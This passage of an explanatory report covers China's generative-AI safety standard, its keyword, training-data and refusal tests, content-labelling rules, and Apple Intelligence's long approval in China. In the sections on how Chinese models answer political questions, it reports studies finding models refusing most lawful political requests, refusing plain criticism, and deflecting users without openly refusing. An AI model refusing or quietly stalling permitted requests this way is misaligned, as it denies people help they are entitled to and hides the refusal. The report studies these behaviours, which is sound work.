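Both texts sort unacceptable content into the same 31 risks, in five groups. The first group, violations of "socialist core values", closely follows the list of banned content in Article 4 of the Interim Measures, from inciting subversion to spreading false information. The group ends with a catch-all for anything else the law prohibits.

The discrimination group covers ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation and health, again with a catch-all for other kinds. Commercial violations include copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets and unfair competition. The group on other people's rights includes harm to someone's health, reputation or privacy and unauthorised use of their likeness. The last group covers wrong or useless answers, mainly in sensitive fields such as medical information and psychological counselling.

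The standard gives the first two groups more weight:

| Group | Number of risks | Minimum keywords per risk | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist core values | 8 | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | none | 20 |
| Rights of others | 7 | none | 20 |
| Accuracy and reliability | 2 | none | 20 |

These minimums add up to 2,500 keywords and 1,130 questions, but the complete keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries and the complete question bank at least 2,000. The provider decides how to distribute the rest, which is most of the keywords and over 40% of the questions, so two companies can comply with very different lists.

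### Checks on training data

Before a provider collects data from a source, such as a website or a published dataset, it must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy" (in practice, content with any of the risks in the first four groups), the provider must not collect from that source. After collection, it must repeat the check and discard the source's data if the share exceeds 5%.

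The provider then filters the remaining data and checks the result in two ways. People review at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean. Software reviews at least 10% of the total, and at least 98% of those items must be clean.

The provider must also use several sources for each language and combine foreign with domestic data "reasonably", though the Standardization Administration of China gives no ratio. The provider must keep licences, contracts and collection records and obtain consent for personal information. A company that adapts someone else's model may find this harder than the filtering, because it may never have seen the original data. A provider that trains on what its users type must let them opt out, and if the opt-out is a menu option, it must be within four clicks of the main screen.

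CSET, which translated the standard, doubts in its introductory note that officials can enforce the stricter measures, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they release new models.

### The question banks and the three limits

A provider writes its own test questions and should update them at least once a month. It needs three banks:

- at least 2,000 questions that could draw out any of the 31 risks
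- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, with 20 or more for each risk in the first two groups
- at least 500 questions that the model should answer

The third question bank must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health, with at least 20 questions on each. Many of these topics are close to the banned ones, so a model cannot pass by avoiding China. The main text requires a model to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or obviously meant to draw out banned content, and to answer all others.

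| Test | Minimum sample | Required result | Failures allowed in that sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of outputs, checked by people | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks | 100 |
| Safety of outputs, checked by software | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks | 100 |
| Questions to refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | 15 |
| Questions to answer | 300 | At most 5% refused | 15 |

The 90% requirement applies to what the model produces before any other software changes it. A provider therefore can't meet it by adding a filter to a model that would otherwise fail. This fits the Guangzhou guide's request for a test account without the provider's extra moderation.

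### A worked example

Suppose a company tests its model on 300 questions from each of the two refusal banks. The model refuses 270 of the questions it should refuse (90%) and 6 of the harmless ones (2%). The model fails because it answered 30 questions it should have refused, twice the limit of 15.

The company makes the model refuse any question that contains certain names or dates. The model now refuses 20 of the 30 questions it had wrongly answered, so it passes that test with 10 wrong answers. But the same names and dates appear in ordinary history questions, and it now refuses 12 more of those. This brings its wrong refusals to 18, or 6%, so it fails the test it had passed before.

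To pass both tests, the company has to train the model to distinguish a question about an event from an attempt to stir people up over it, which is much harder than matching words. The company will also want a margin of safety, because with random samples of 300, a model that refuses 5% of all harmless questions would pass only about 57% of the time, compared with about 98% for a model that refuses 3%.

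The limit on wrong refusals is also the only one of the three that a company can fail by being too cautious. A refusal would normally count as clean output, so a company can improve its other two scores by refusing more.

### Whether a provider must build on a filed model

Under the 2024 document, a provider that built its service on another company's foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others can adapt) had to use one that was already filed. The 2025 standard has no such requirement and only recommends that providers disclose which foundation model they use.

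The old clause may be one source of the reports that Apple had to use a Chinese model. Few foreign companies had filed a model, so in most cases a filed model would have been Chinese.

A filed model is still easier to use, because a company that calls one directly can usually register its product instead of filing it. No published rule settles whether officials would accept an adapted American model that came from a lawful source and passed the tests.

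### Applying chatbot rules to a phone

Like the Interim Measures, the standard seems to have been written mainly for online chatbots. It refers to homepages, staff who monitor the service and users the provider can suspend. The test questions also fit a chatbot better than Apple's writing aids, which mostly shorten or correct text that users supply. A tester could submit a banned slogan for proofreading, but the standard has no instructions for scoring the result.

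The new section on devices deals with some of these problems. The phone must activate the service through an official channel on first use. The phone must also contain a security module that checks generated content, for example against a keyword list, and keeps safety logs. The filter that the press has reported on Chinese iPhones, discussed below, would fit this description.

Keyword lists are harder to keep current on a phone than on a server. A provider should revise its list at least once a week, but a phone that has been offline for a month still has last month's list, so a term that has become sensitive since then will get through. The Standardization Administration of China accepts this gap and requires regular updates only when the phone is connected. The provider must also fix security flaws in the model promptly, for instance by sending out a patch, and repeatedly remind users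 who have put off a major update, though it doesn't have to force the update on them.

The provider must also have a complaints channel, such as a phone line or email address, and a time limit for handling complaints. But if a customer complains about an offensive summary, Apple may have neither the original message nor the summary. It would have to ask the customer for both and find out which versions of the model and keyword list were on the phone.

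The safety logs could help with this, but they are awkward for a company that advertises privacy. The standard lets the provider choose between logs the phone can upload and logs that can be exported on the device, so Apple could comply without routinely collecting them. The standard sets no retention period and doesn't specify who may demand an export.

The limit on repeated banned inputs is similarly difficult to apply offline, because a phone can count only the attempts made on it, while a server can count a user's attempts across all devices.

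### Visible and hidden labels

The labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. The main text is the Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), which four agencies, including the CAC, issued that March. According to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, the combination of visible and hidden labels comes from regulations that took effect in January 2023 and cover "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated or AI-altered media.

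Content that could confuse the public must carry a visible label. A mandatory standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), sets out the technical details. Text needs a phrase such as "AI生成" ("AI-generated") or a superscript "AI" at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in between. On a picture, the phrase goes along an edge or in a corner. Its lettering must be at least 5% as high as the length of the picture's shortest side, or 150 pixels for a photo of 3,000 by 4,000 pixels. Audio can carry a spoken notice or the letters "AI" in Morse code.

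Hidden labels go into a file's metadata, the descriptive information stored inside it. A field called "AIGC" records whether the content is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated, who produced it and its unique number. A service must add this field whether or not the content might confuse anyone.

A provider must also submit materials on its labelling when it files an algorithm or undergoes a safety assessment. App stores, including Apple's, must check similar materials from developers who offer generative AI.

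### Rewritten text and edited photos

The labelling standard's typical cases for a visible label include "intelligent writing" services that imitate a person in generating or editing text, where this could mislead the public. An email that Writing Tools has completely rewritten comes close to this description and one with a corrected comma hardly does, but neither set of rules draws a line between the two.

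For text, the provider may put the notice in the interface or beside the text instead of inside it, so a line in the Writing Tools window might be enough. Someone who received the text by email would not see that line. If the service lets users download, copy or export the content, the file must have a visible label, but it is unclear whether an email counts as a file. Hidden labels also don't suit pasted text, because a sentence pasted into a chat has no file metadata.

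The Chinese central government also allows providers to give users an unlabelled version on request, if the service agreement makes clear that the user then becomes responsible for labelling. The provider must keep the relevant logs for at least six months, which on a phone raises the same privacy problem as the safety logs.

Images generated from text descriptions are on the list of typical cases, so Image Playground would normally need visible labels. Custom emoji are harder to label because the standard also requires legible lettering, and lettering at 5% of an emoji's height would be illegible. Apple could argue that they need no visible label because nobody will mistake a cartoon cat for a real one.

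Whether an edited photo needs a label depends on how much the edit changes it. A face swap clearly needs one if it could mislead people, and any edit that significantly alters the information in a picture may need one too. Using Clean Up to remove a stranger from a beach photo probably doesn't require a label, but removing a politician from a photo of a meeting probably does. No rule specifically covers minor retouching, and software on a phone can't easily tell these two cases apart.

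The hidden label may apply even to the beach photo, because the software generated the patch of sand where the stranger stood. Social media platforms must check uploaded files for this label and put a prominent notice beside any content it marks as AI-generated. A user who edited one corner of a picture could then find the whole post marked as AI-generated.

*AIGC标识义务的检视与定位*, an article by legal scholars in a Chinese university journal, criticises this lack of precision. It finds that the Measures give different parties overlapping duties, set inconsistent standards for fulfilling them and provide no proper remedies. It recommends clearer limits and room for exceptions.

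The officials who designed the labelling system put low cost ahead of robustness. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* translates a February 2026 article by Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC bureau responsible for network technology. Yu acknowledges that digital watermarks, which are built into the content itself, are more robust than metadata, but says many smaller platforms lack the skills to use them. Metadata is easily lost, since a screenshot of a picture does not keep the original's metadata.

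Yu reports that major services labelled more than 150 billion items in the first four months, which shows that large companies complied on a huge scale. In a survey by TC260's secretariat, 76.4% of respondents had noticed more labels a month after the rules took effect, and 60% found them helpful in recognising AI content. The survey is weaker evidence of success because TC260 also published guidance for the system.

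### How Chinese models answer political questions

No study has yet tested Apple's Chinese service, but researchers have tested several models from Chinese companies, including versions of Qwen. The researchers usually download the models or connect to them directly, so their results may differ from what a user sees in an app.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four of them Chinese. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that censors had removed from social media, and asked each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five foreign models exceeded 3%.

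Some answers were worse than refusals because they were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist. DeepSeek was completely wrong in about 22% of its answers, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM were within the foreign range, so the evidence is less consistent on accuracy than on refusals.

Pan and Xu also considered whether Chinese training data or weaker technology could explain the gap. The difference between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that general weakness is not the main cause. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was tested in a version released before the Interim Measures took effect. This suggests that regulation contributed to the refusals, but ChatGLM is a single model with academic origins, and the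 study doesn't establish causation.

A newer experiment, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), isolates the political element better. It used 72 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, each written in three versions set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, for 216 prompts in all. Only the names of the cities and the word for the government differed between versions. Four Chinese models (Qwen3.8 Max, DeepSeek, Doubao and Kimi K2.6) refused 86.1% of the English-language requests about China, 24.0% of those about the foreign country and 28.5% of those about the invented place. Kimi, for example, helped organise a petition in a Canadian city but refused to do so for Chinese cities.

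The Chinese models also refused more often when requests involved organising people, even in support of the government. They refused 23.6% of requests to express a pro-government opinion and 53.7% of requests to mobilise others behind one. They refused 42% of requests that only criticised the government. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, three of the four could distinguish criticism from mobilisation, correctly recognising plain criticism about 95% of the time.

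The models deflected requests without openly refusing in 23% of their Chinese answers, for instance by pointing the user to official channels, compared with 2% of their English answers. The gap between requests about China and those about other countries was also smaller in Chinese, at roughly 20 percentage points, compared with 62 in English. A test that counts only open refusals, as the two studies' main figures do, will miss some of this behaviour.

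These results warrant caution. American models in the same experiment also refused more often when the setting was China (22.9%) than when it was the foreign country (0%). A broader comparison of political and non-political harmful requests found no statistically reliable difference between Chinese and American models. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), which asked models about political figures, found that Chinese companies' models refused more questions about Chinese figures, but it warns that some apparent refusals only mean that the model didn't know the person.

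A 42% refusal rate for plain criticism looks incompatible with a 5% limit on wrong refusals, but the models may still have passed the official test, because each provider writes its own bank of questions that should get an answer. A provider can fill that bank with uncontroversial questions, such as the height of Mount Tai or the duties of the National People's Congress. However, the main text of the standard requires answers to all questions that are not obviously extreme or meant to draw out banned content, and a request for help with a lawful petition seems to be neither.

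Liu and colleagues suggest that companies may be overcautious because they risk more by leaving prohibited content available than by refusing too much. Liu and colleagues can't rule out other explanations, such as the training data.

### Safety or censorship

Officials present the rules as a matter of safety. The standard's introduction describes generative AI as convenient but a source of many new risks that require a minimum level of safety. Yu cites disinformation, deepfake fraud, declining public trust, and threats to social stability and national security as reasons for labelling. IPTC's *China and Spain introduce AI-generated content labelling requirements* quotes a report in the state newspaper *China Daily* in which a CAC spokesperson says the aim is to end the misuse of generative AI.

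Critics see the rules as an extension of Chinese censorship. Pan and Xu define censorship as content restrictions that a government compels companies to carry out, and place the Interim Measures in this tradition. CSET's translation of a draft companion standard on training data, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, notes that "safety" there includes suppressing criticism of Communist Party rule as well as preventing disinformation and protecting people from physical harm.

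Both descriptions are accurate for different parts of the rules. Regulators in many countries worry about discrimination, privacy, copyright and fake videos, and the Chinese tests for these would be unremarkable elsewhere. The dispute is mainly about the first group of risks, which includes both terrorism and "harming the national image". A terrorist manual can get people killed, whereas an unflattering answer about the government mostly embarrasses it. The experiment with the city names also supports the critics, because the models treated a petition very differently from the same petition with a Canadian city in it, even though it was no more dangerous to the person signing it in the test prompt.

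The limit on wrong refusals is the best evidence for the officials' position, since a regulator that only wanted silence would not require models to discuss China's political system and history. But the answers also have to pass the test for political content. An answer from one Chinese model in Pan and Xu's study would probably pass both tests. The model answered a question about internet censorship by explaining that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law", without mentioning the blocking system known as the Great Firewall.

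## Apple's application from February 2025 to July 2026

Apple completed its filing in China about 25 months after announcing Apple Intelligence. It spent roughly the first eight months looking for a Chinese partner, and the remaining 17 came after it had reportedly applied. The CAC publishes nothing about pending applications and Apple said little about its own, so most of the known dates before July 2026 come from news reports citing unnamed sources.

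### The search for a Chinese partner

Apple began testing Chinese developers' models in 2023, before it announced any Apple Intelligence features. The technology news site The Information reported that Apple chose Baidu, the search company that makes the Ernie models, as its main partner, according to a summary in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

Baidu was an obvious candidate. The Chongqing newspaper 重庆商报 pointed out in January 2025 that Baidu was already the default search engine for Safari and Siri in China, and that Honor and Samsung were using its Ernie model in their phones. By the time Apple presented Apple Intelligence in June 2024, Apple had also been in contact with Alibaba and the start-up Baichuan. In December 2024, the foreign press reported that engineers from Apple and Baidu were adapting Ernie 4.0, and that Apple was paying for its use, retraining and fine-tuning.

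Firstpost's *Apple teams up with Alibaba to bring its AI services* (2025) reports that Apple and Baidu had trouble getting satisfactory answers from Baidu's models. To improve them, Baidu wanted more access to user data than Apple would allow. On 19 December 2024, Reuters reported that Apple was talking to Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Firstpost says neither company met Apple's standards, and Apple settled on Alibaba.

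TechNode (2025), again relaying The Information, reported in February 2025 that Baidu was no longer Apple's main supplier but was still developing search features and a better Chinese-language Siri for the company. Firstpost therefore goes too far in describing the work with Baidu as having fallen apart. Apple had signed non-exclusive agreements with several Chinese companies to spread its risk.

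MacTech reported that while Apple was looking, a senior CAC official said foreign phone makers would face a "difficult and long process" unless they worked with local firms. The official said the process would be "simple and straightforward" if they used Chinese models that had already been approved, which sounds much like registration. Apple wanted features it had developed jointly with its partner, which was probably less simple than what the official had in mind.

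### The reported submission and Joe Tsai's confirmation

On 11 February 2025, The Information reported that Apple had started working with Alibaba and that the two companies had submitted the features they had developed together to the CAC. Gruber (2025) quoted the passage, which attributes both claims to one person with direct knowledge of the decision. Many other outlets repeated the news, including Business Recorder in *Apple teams up with Alibaba to bring AI features for iPhones*, but they cited the same report.

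In June 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the companies had submitted several AI products "this year". If both newspapers' sources were right and were talking about the same products, the first submission was made between 1 January and 11 February 2025.

Apple's partnership with Alibaba is much better documented. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed it on 13 February 2025 at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. CGTN's *Alibaba confirms partnership with Apple on AI features* (2025) quoted him as saying, "They want to use our AI to power their phones," and Gulf Business' *Chinese iPhones* carried the same quote from Reuters. Alibaba's Hong Kong shares rose by more than 9% to a three-year high. Caixin's *Apple, Alibaba Join Forces to Bring AI to iPhones in China* (2025) also reported the partnership, citing the magazine's own sources. Tsai's widely quoted remarks were about the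 partnership, not an application.

Apple reportedly chose Alibaba partly for the personal data Alibaba holds on its users' shopping. That reason is a little odd, since Apple had just refused to share user data with Baidu, although Alibaba already had the shopping data and Apple would not have had to share any.

### Objections in Washington

Opposition to the partnership surfaced first in the United States. On Saturday 17 May 2025, the *New York Times* reported that the White House and congressional officials had been examining the plan for months (Yang, 2025, *Alibaba shares slide as AI deal with Apple faces U.S. scrutiny*). Alibaba's shares fell by as much as 4.8% when the Hong Kong stock exchange reopened on Monday.

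Officials mainly worried that Apple would help a Chinese competitor improve its AI. They feared that Chinese AI companies would use data collected through the partnership to refine their models and would eventually benefit China's military, according to MacRumors' *Apple's AI Partnership With Alibaba Draws Scrutiny From Washington* (2025). Defence and intelligence officials were also looking into Alibaba's ties to the Communist Party and the armed forces. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said, "we just don't want American companies helping Chinese companies run faster," as quoted in iDrop News' *Apple to Launch Apple Intelligence in China amid US Concerns*.

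iDrop News also wrote that lawmakers were worried about personal data from US citizens. That fits poorly with a service meant for iPhones in China.

White House officials and members of the House Select Committee on China asked Apple executives what data the company would share with Alibaba and whether it was making commitments to Chinese regulators. The American Bazaar, citing anonymous sources, reported that the executives could not answer most of the questions. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a senior member of the House Intelligence Committee, called the lack of transparency "extremely disturbing".

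The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau expressed concerns to both companies but had no legal means of blocking the partnership, according to iClarified's *Apple AI Launch in China Delayed Amid Approval Roadblocks and Trade Tensions* (2025), a summary of the *Financial Times* report. US officials could embarrass Apple over the partnership or threaten new rules, but Chinese regulators would decide on the application.

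### The stall in Beijing and the launch dates that passed

On 4 June 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the applications had stalled at the CAC. It cited two people familiar with the matter, who blamed growing geopolitical uncertainty between China and the United States. The Standard covered the story under the headline "Apple and Alibaba's AI rollout in China delayed by Trump's trade war".

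iClarified's summary includes a more specific explanation from one of the sources. Beijing was taking longer to review deals with an American side, especially in sensitive fields such as AI, and these deals needed final clearance from the State Council, China's cabinet. The State Council was also involved in the trade negotiations. The same person cautioned that things could change and that the applications might move faster once the State Council agreed. Apple, Alibaba, the CAC and the State Council did not respond to the newspaper's requests for comment.

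The trade dispute was at its worst that spring. MacRumors noted that Donald Trump had raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145% in April, then exempted some of Apple's products and paused some of the increases for 90 days.

MacRumors had linked the Chinese launch to iOS 18.6, an iPhone update due that summer. Neither that update nor iOS 26 in September brought the features to China. The press also mentioned April 2025, but according to Firstpost, this was Apple's internal target for offering the features in simplified Chinese to users outside mainland China.

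In June 2025, Alibaba released versions of its Qwen3 models for MLX, Apple's framework for running machine-learning models on its own chips. iDrop News thought this could mean Apple Intelligence would soon launch in China, but it did not. Any developer can use MLX, so Alibaba could have released the models without a partnership with Apple.

In October 2025, Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, told a forum in Shanghai that the company was working to bring Apple Intelligence features to China but gave no timeline, according to The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval*.

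### The accidental release of 31 March 2026

In the early hours of 31 March 2026, some iPhone owners in mainland China noticed that the "Siri" entry in their settings had become "Apple Intelligence and Siri". They could download the AI models and turn the features on. Technology bloggers said this worked on the iPhone 15 Pro and later with iOS 26.4, according to City News Service's *Apple Says Chinese Mainland iPhone AI Rollout Not Official* (2026). Some iPad users also got the features.

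Most of the older Apple Intelligence features were available, labelled as beta. Users posted screenshots of live translation, writing tools, photo clean-up, custom emoji and Image Playground. On the iPhone 16 and later, they could reportedly open Visual Intelligence with the camera button.

At first, nobody outside Apple knew whether the release was intentional. Christoffel, in *Apple Intelligence rolling out now in China, per user reports*, considered whether it was an accident but decided it was too widespread for that. Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, disagreed. He argued that Apple would not launch AI in such an important market without an announcement or in the middle of the night, and that the software appeared to use reverse image search from Google, whose services China blocks.

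Gurman was right. CnTechPost's *Apple pulls AI features in China hours after surprise midnight launch* (2026) reports that Apple withdrew the features after about three hours. The new settings entry disappeared, and people who had already downloaded the models lost access to them. A later Chinese report, iTiger's *Apple's AI Service for China Receives Official Green Light After Two-Year Wait*, places the incident on 15 July, the day of the CAC's notice, and says it lasted about an hour. That date is wrong, since several outlets had described the incident in March, and CnTechPost's figure of three hours is probably more accurate too.

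Apple said in a statement that a software bug had briefly given users in China access to AI models normally available only in other regions, according to *Apple fixes glitch that enabled Apple Intelligence access in China* (Ma, 2026). Apple told the Chinese news service Cailian that it was "actively pushing" for a launch and that the timing depended on regulatory approval.

In a post quoted by MacTech (2026), Gurman wrote that Apple Intelligence had launched in China in error and had been "ready to go for months", which seems to mean that Apple had accidentally released a finished Chinese version. Apple's statement suggests instead that a regional block had failed and that Chinese users had received the foreign version.

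The evidence from users is mixed. eWeek's *Apple Intelligence Just Leaked in China (It Wasn’t Supposed to)* notes that Google's image search is part of the foreign version, so its appearance supports Apple's account. But City News Service described screenshots in which the system identified its model as Baidu's Ernie, which a foreign version would have had no reason to contain. City News Service also mentioned a beta version labelled for the Chinese mainland. The screenshots are weak evidence, because language models are often wrong about their own identity and screenshots are easy to fake, but a mixture of foreign and Chinese components would explain all of these reports. If the leaked software was even partly the Chinese version, Apple still had to remove a Google feature from it.

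The mistake also created a legal risk. You Yunting, a lawyer in Shanghai, said that officials could treat it as offering a service without the required security evaluation and filing, and could penalise Apple under the Interim Measures. The risk was probably small, since the penalties are mild and Apple had corrected the problem before most of its Chinese customers woke up. The timing was still unlucky, since the CAC began its campaign against unfiled AI products in April. The incident did not stop Apple from completing its filing 99 days later, on 8 July.

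### How long it took

The answer depends on where the count begins.

| Counting from | Start | Time until 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement of Apple Intelligence | June 2024 | About 25 months |
| First release in the United States | October 2024 | About 20 months |
| Reported submission to the CAC | By 11 February 2025 | About 17 months |

Headlines such as Wallstreetcn's described a "two-year wait". That is a fair description of the wait for Apple's Chinese customers, but it overstates how long the regulator took, because Apple had reportedly submitted nothing for about a third of that time. The US release is a better starting point for comparing regions. Users in the European Union got the features in April 2025, about six months after Americans.

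The 17 months in the last row is the figure to compare with other companies' filings, and it is far longer than the two-month average that Beijing officials report. But it is accurate only if a single application was under review throughout, which nobody has confirmed.

### Whether the first application was the one that succeeded

Apple reportedly submitted an application with Alibaba in February 2025. The published facts don't show whether Apple completed that application after many rounds of corrections or abandoned it and submitted a new one.

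The *Financial Times* report, as quoted by 9to5Mac, refers to "multiple AI products" and to applications in the plural, but the CAC's July 2026 list has only one entry for Apple. The companies may have merged or dropped some applications. Others may have been registrations, or filings that Alibaba made in its own name. The early reports do not specify which company formally applied, but the July entry names Apple's Shanghai subsidiary.

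Apple's reported filing number appears to contain the date 16 June 2025. If so, the file was opened or numbered four months after the reported submission and twelve days after the *Financial Times* wrote that the applications had stalled. That would fit either a new application or an old one that the Shanghai office had finally accepted as complete.

The word "application" is ambiguous here because a company has to start again only after a rejection at the national stage. Apple could therefore have replaced nearly everything in its file without submitting a new application. Its March 2026 statement that it was "engaged in the process" was consistent with all of these possibilities, and Apple may have intended that.

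### Trade tension as an explanation

Trade tension is the best-sourced explanation for the delay. The *Financial Times* report cites two people familiar with the matter and describes how the dispute could have held up a technical review, because the same cabinet was handling both. The timing also fits, since the report appeared two months after the April tariffs.

The trade war explains the delay less well after late October 2025, when Trump and Xi Jinping ended the worst of it with a broad truce. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Cited Alibaba on China Military Aid in Oct. 7 Memo* (2025) dates the truce indirectly, placing the memo about three weeks before it. Apple's approval took more than eight months after the truce, a very slow response from the CAC if the trade war had been the only obstacle.

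Relations between Washington and Apple's Chinese partners were also getting worse. In the October memo, the Pentagon concluded that Alibaba and Baidu belonged on its list of companies that aid the Chinese military. It briefly named them in February 2026 and formally added both on 8 June, Fortune (2026) reported. The listing has few immediate legal effects, but a listed company can lose military contracts and research funding. On 8 July, the day of Apple's filing, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China wrote to the owner of two Washington sports teams about the teams' sponsorship deals with Alibaba, according to the committee's *Owner of Capitals, Wizards Should Cut Ties with Chinese Military Company Alibaba* (2026). It would be odd for Beijing to release Apple's filing at this point if it had been holding it back to put pressure on Washington.

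Two further arguments for the explanation are plausible, but neither has a source comparable to those of June 2025. The first concerns Trump's visit to Beijing. *Pentagon Adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD to Chinese Military Groups Blacklist* (Fu, 2026) places the visit roughly three weeks before the Pentagon's announcement, and so about seven weeks before Apple's filing. A decision reached around the summit might well have taken that long to pass through the CAC. The second is that Chinese officials may have wanted Alibaba to keep such a prominent American customer just as the Pentagon was blacklisting the Chinese company.

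The CAC gave the same filing date to Apple, South Korea's Samsung, and five Chinese phone makers. A dispute with the United States can explain why Apple waited, but not why Huawei's filing has the same date.

### A regulator without a settled route for phones

The seven filings may share a date because the CAC had not yet decided how to handle models that run on phones. Caixin reported that the July list was the first on which the CAC cleared models made for smartphones. Officials may have spent 2025 and early 2026 working out how to test such models, then processed all the waiting companies together.

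A new section of the technical standard, on models that run on a device, also took effect in November 2025, about nine months after Apple's reported submission. An application made in February 2025 would therefore have begun before the standard covered its most unusual feature. This might have delayed approval, either because officials preferred to wait for the new text or because Apple had to add components that the section required, such as the security module.

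However, no official has said that this happened. The Interim Measures applied to phones from the start, and the CAC cited no new rule when it published the seven filings. Chinese phone makers had been selling phones with AI features for some time, so officials evidently had some way of dealing with them, even if it relied on models filed for use on servers. The CAC might also have finished some of the reviews months earlier and given all seven filings the same date, perhaps to avoid appearing to favor an American company.

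This explanation also accounts for only the later part of the delay, because officials had no reason to devise a test for Apple's on-device model before Apple submitted the model.

### Apple's changes of partner and model

Apple was responsible for much of the delay in the first eight months, before February 2025. It worked with Baidu, was dissatisfied, talked to Tencent and ByteDance, and then chose Alibaba. The CAC official's advice gave Apple a strong reason to have a partner, but no regulator forced it to change partners.

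It is harder to tell whether Apple also slowed its own application after that. The most suggestive evidence is the August 2026 reports that Apple had trained its own language model for China. The February 2025 application reportedly concerned features developed with Alibaba. If Apple originally planned to rely on Qwen and later replaced it with its own model, it would have needed new tests on new training data. The filing number contains what may be a June 2025 date, which might mark the change. Apple would also have moved further from the "simple and straightforward" process that the CAC official had promised to users of approved Chinese models.

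Gurman's report that the features had been "ready to go for months" is the best evidence against this. Like Apple, he said they lacked regulatory approval, and he added that the software was not the problem. If that was true in March 2026, Apple must have finished its main development work by late 2025 or early 2026 at the latest. But software that Apple considers ready can still fail a regulator's test, and a company that has to retrain its model after each round of comments is both waiting for the regulator and changing its model. In July, Wallstreetcn still listed the reliance on Google's image search among the problems Apple had to solve.

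### Evidence that could decide between them

Each of the three explanations is strongest for a different period, and the most likely history combines them. Apple's search for a partner explains the months up to February 2025. Good sources support trade tension as the explanation for that spring and early summer. From the October truce to July 2026, the lack of a settled approval route for phones seems the best explanation of the three. The evidence for it is circumstantial and rests mainly on the shared filing date.

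Samsung's application date would help a great deal in explaining Apple's long wait, because Samsung is also a foreign company with an on-device service but is not American. If Samsung also applied in early 2025 and waited until July 2026, the trade war would look much less important and the problem with phones much more important. If it applied in the spring of 2026 and finished in three months, Apple's wait would need an explanation specific to Apple or to the United States. The filing numbers of the other six services might give a first indication, if their digits are dates.

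It is hard to tell how much of the delay was due to politics and how much to Apple's own changes without knowing when Apple submitted the model that finally passed. If Apple submitted it in February 2025 and barely changed it afterwards, the authorities kept a nearly finished product waiting for 17 months, but if Apple submitted it in early 2026, most of that time went into building a different product. The Shanghai office's correspondence with Apple would show the submission date and any instruction from the State Council to wait, but neither side has an obvious reason to publish it.

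## The Apple, Alibaba and Baidu models in the Chinese version

The Chinese version of Apple Intelligence runs mainly on Apple's own models. Alibaba's Qwen handles harder requests over the internet if the user agrees, and Baidu supplies the default image search. The companies' announcements suggest that the July filing cleared Apple's models for use in the iPhone. Much of the press has described the product as powered by Qwen, which would mean that the filing cleared Alibaba's model instead.

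### Conflicting accounts

According to TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen to be integrated into Apple Intelligence* (2026), Alibaba announced on the afternoon of the CAC's notice that it would integrate Qwen into Apple Intelligence, so that users could use Qwen to interpret text and pictures or create content without switching apps. Alibaba did not say what would run the rest of Apple Intelligence, so headlines saying Qwen would power the whole rollout went beyond its statement.

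A month later, on 14 August, Reuters published a different account, which ChinaTechNews summarises in *Apple Turns to Alibaba to Help Build AI Model for China* (2026). Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Apple had trained its own large language model for China with Alibaba's support, and planned to pair it with Qwen and technology from Baidu. The role of each system was still unclear.

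PhoneArena's *Apple has trained its own AI model for the Chinese market* took this to mean that Apple would not rely on another company's model in China, which overlooks the planned pairing with Qwen. It also called this a break with Apple's earlier strategy. That is doubtful, because Bloomberg had reported in February 2025 that the on-device models would remain Apple's, as BGR noted. If Bloomberg was right, Apple probably did not replace a Qwen-based design with its own model while the CAC was reviewing the application.

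Apple announced the Chinese launch on 31 October 2026, Beijing time. Constantin reported in *Apple confirms its AI features reach China in December, with Qwen* (2026) that the features run on Apple's own models and that users can use Qwen in Siri, Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence. In a press release quoted by the consumer-technology site Jiguo (极果) in *国行Apple智能来了！* (2026), Apple wrote that Qwen would be available "in some Apple Intelligence experiences" and that Apple Intelligence as a whole is "driven by generative models built by Apple".

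Alibaba's announcement that day named the same three places where users would find Qwen, according to Xinhua's *Alibaba's Qwen AI model to integrate into Apple Intelligence in landmark partnership* (2026). Alibaba also said users could choose whether to turn Qwen on. Because Qwen is optional, it can't be the model that summarizes notifications or removes strangers from photos.

Even so, the state newspaper China Daily headlined its story *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026). Xinhua quoted Wang Xiaojie, an AI expert at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, as saying that a top global hardware maker was for the first time using a Chinese model as its "primary system-level AI backbone" in China.

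Wang's description has some basis, since Qwen gets the difficult questions and users may remember its answers better than anything Apple's model did. But the word "primary" conflicts with both Apple's and Alibaba's announcements, and Alibaba would have every reason to advertise Qwen as the backbone if it were.

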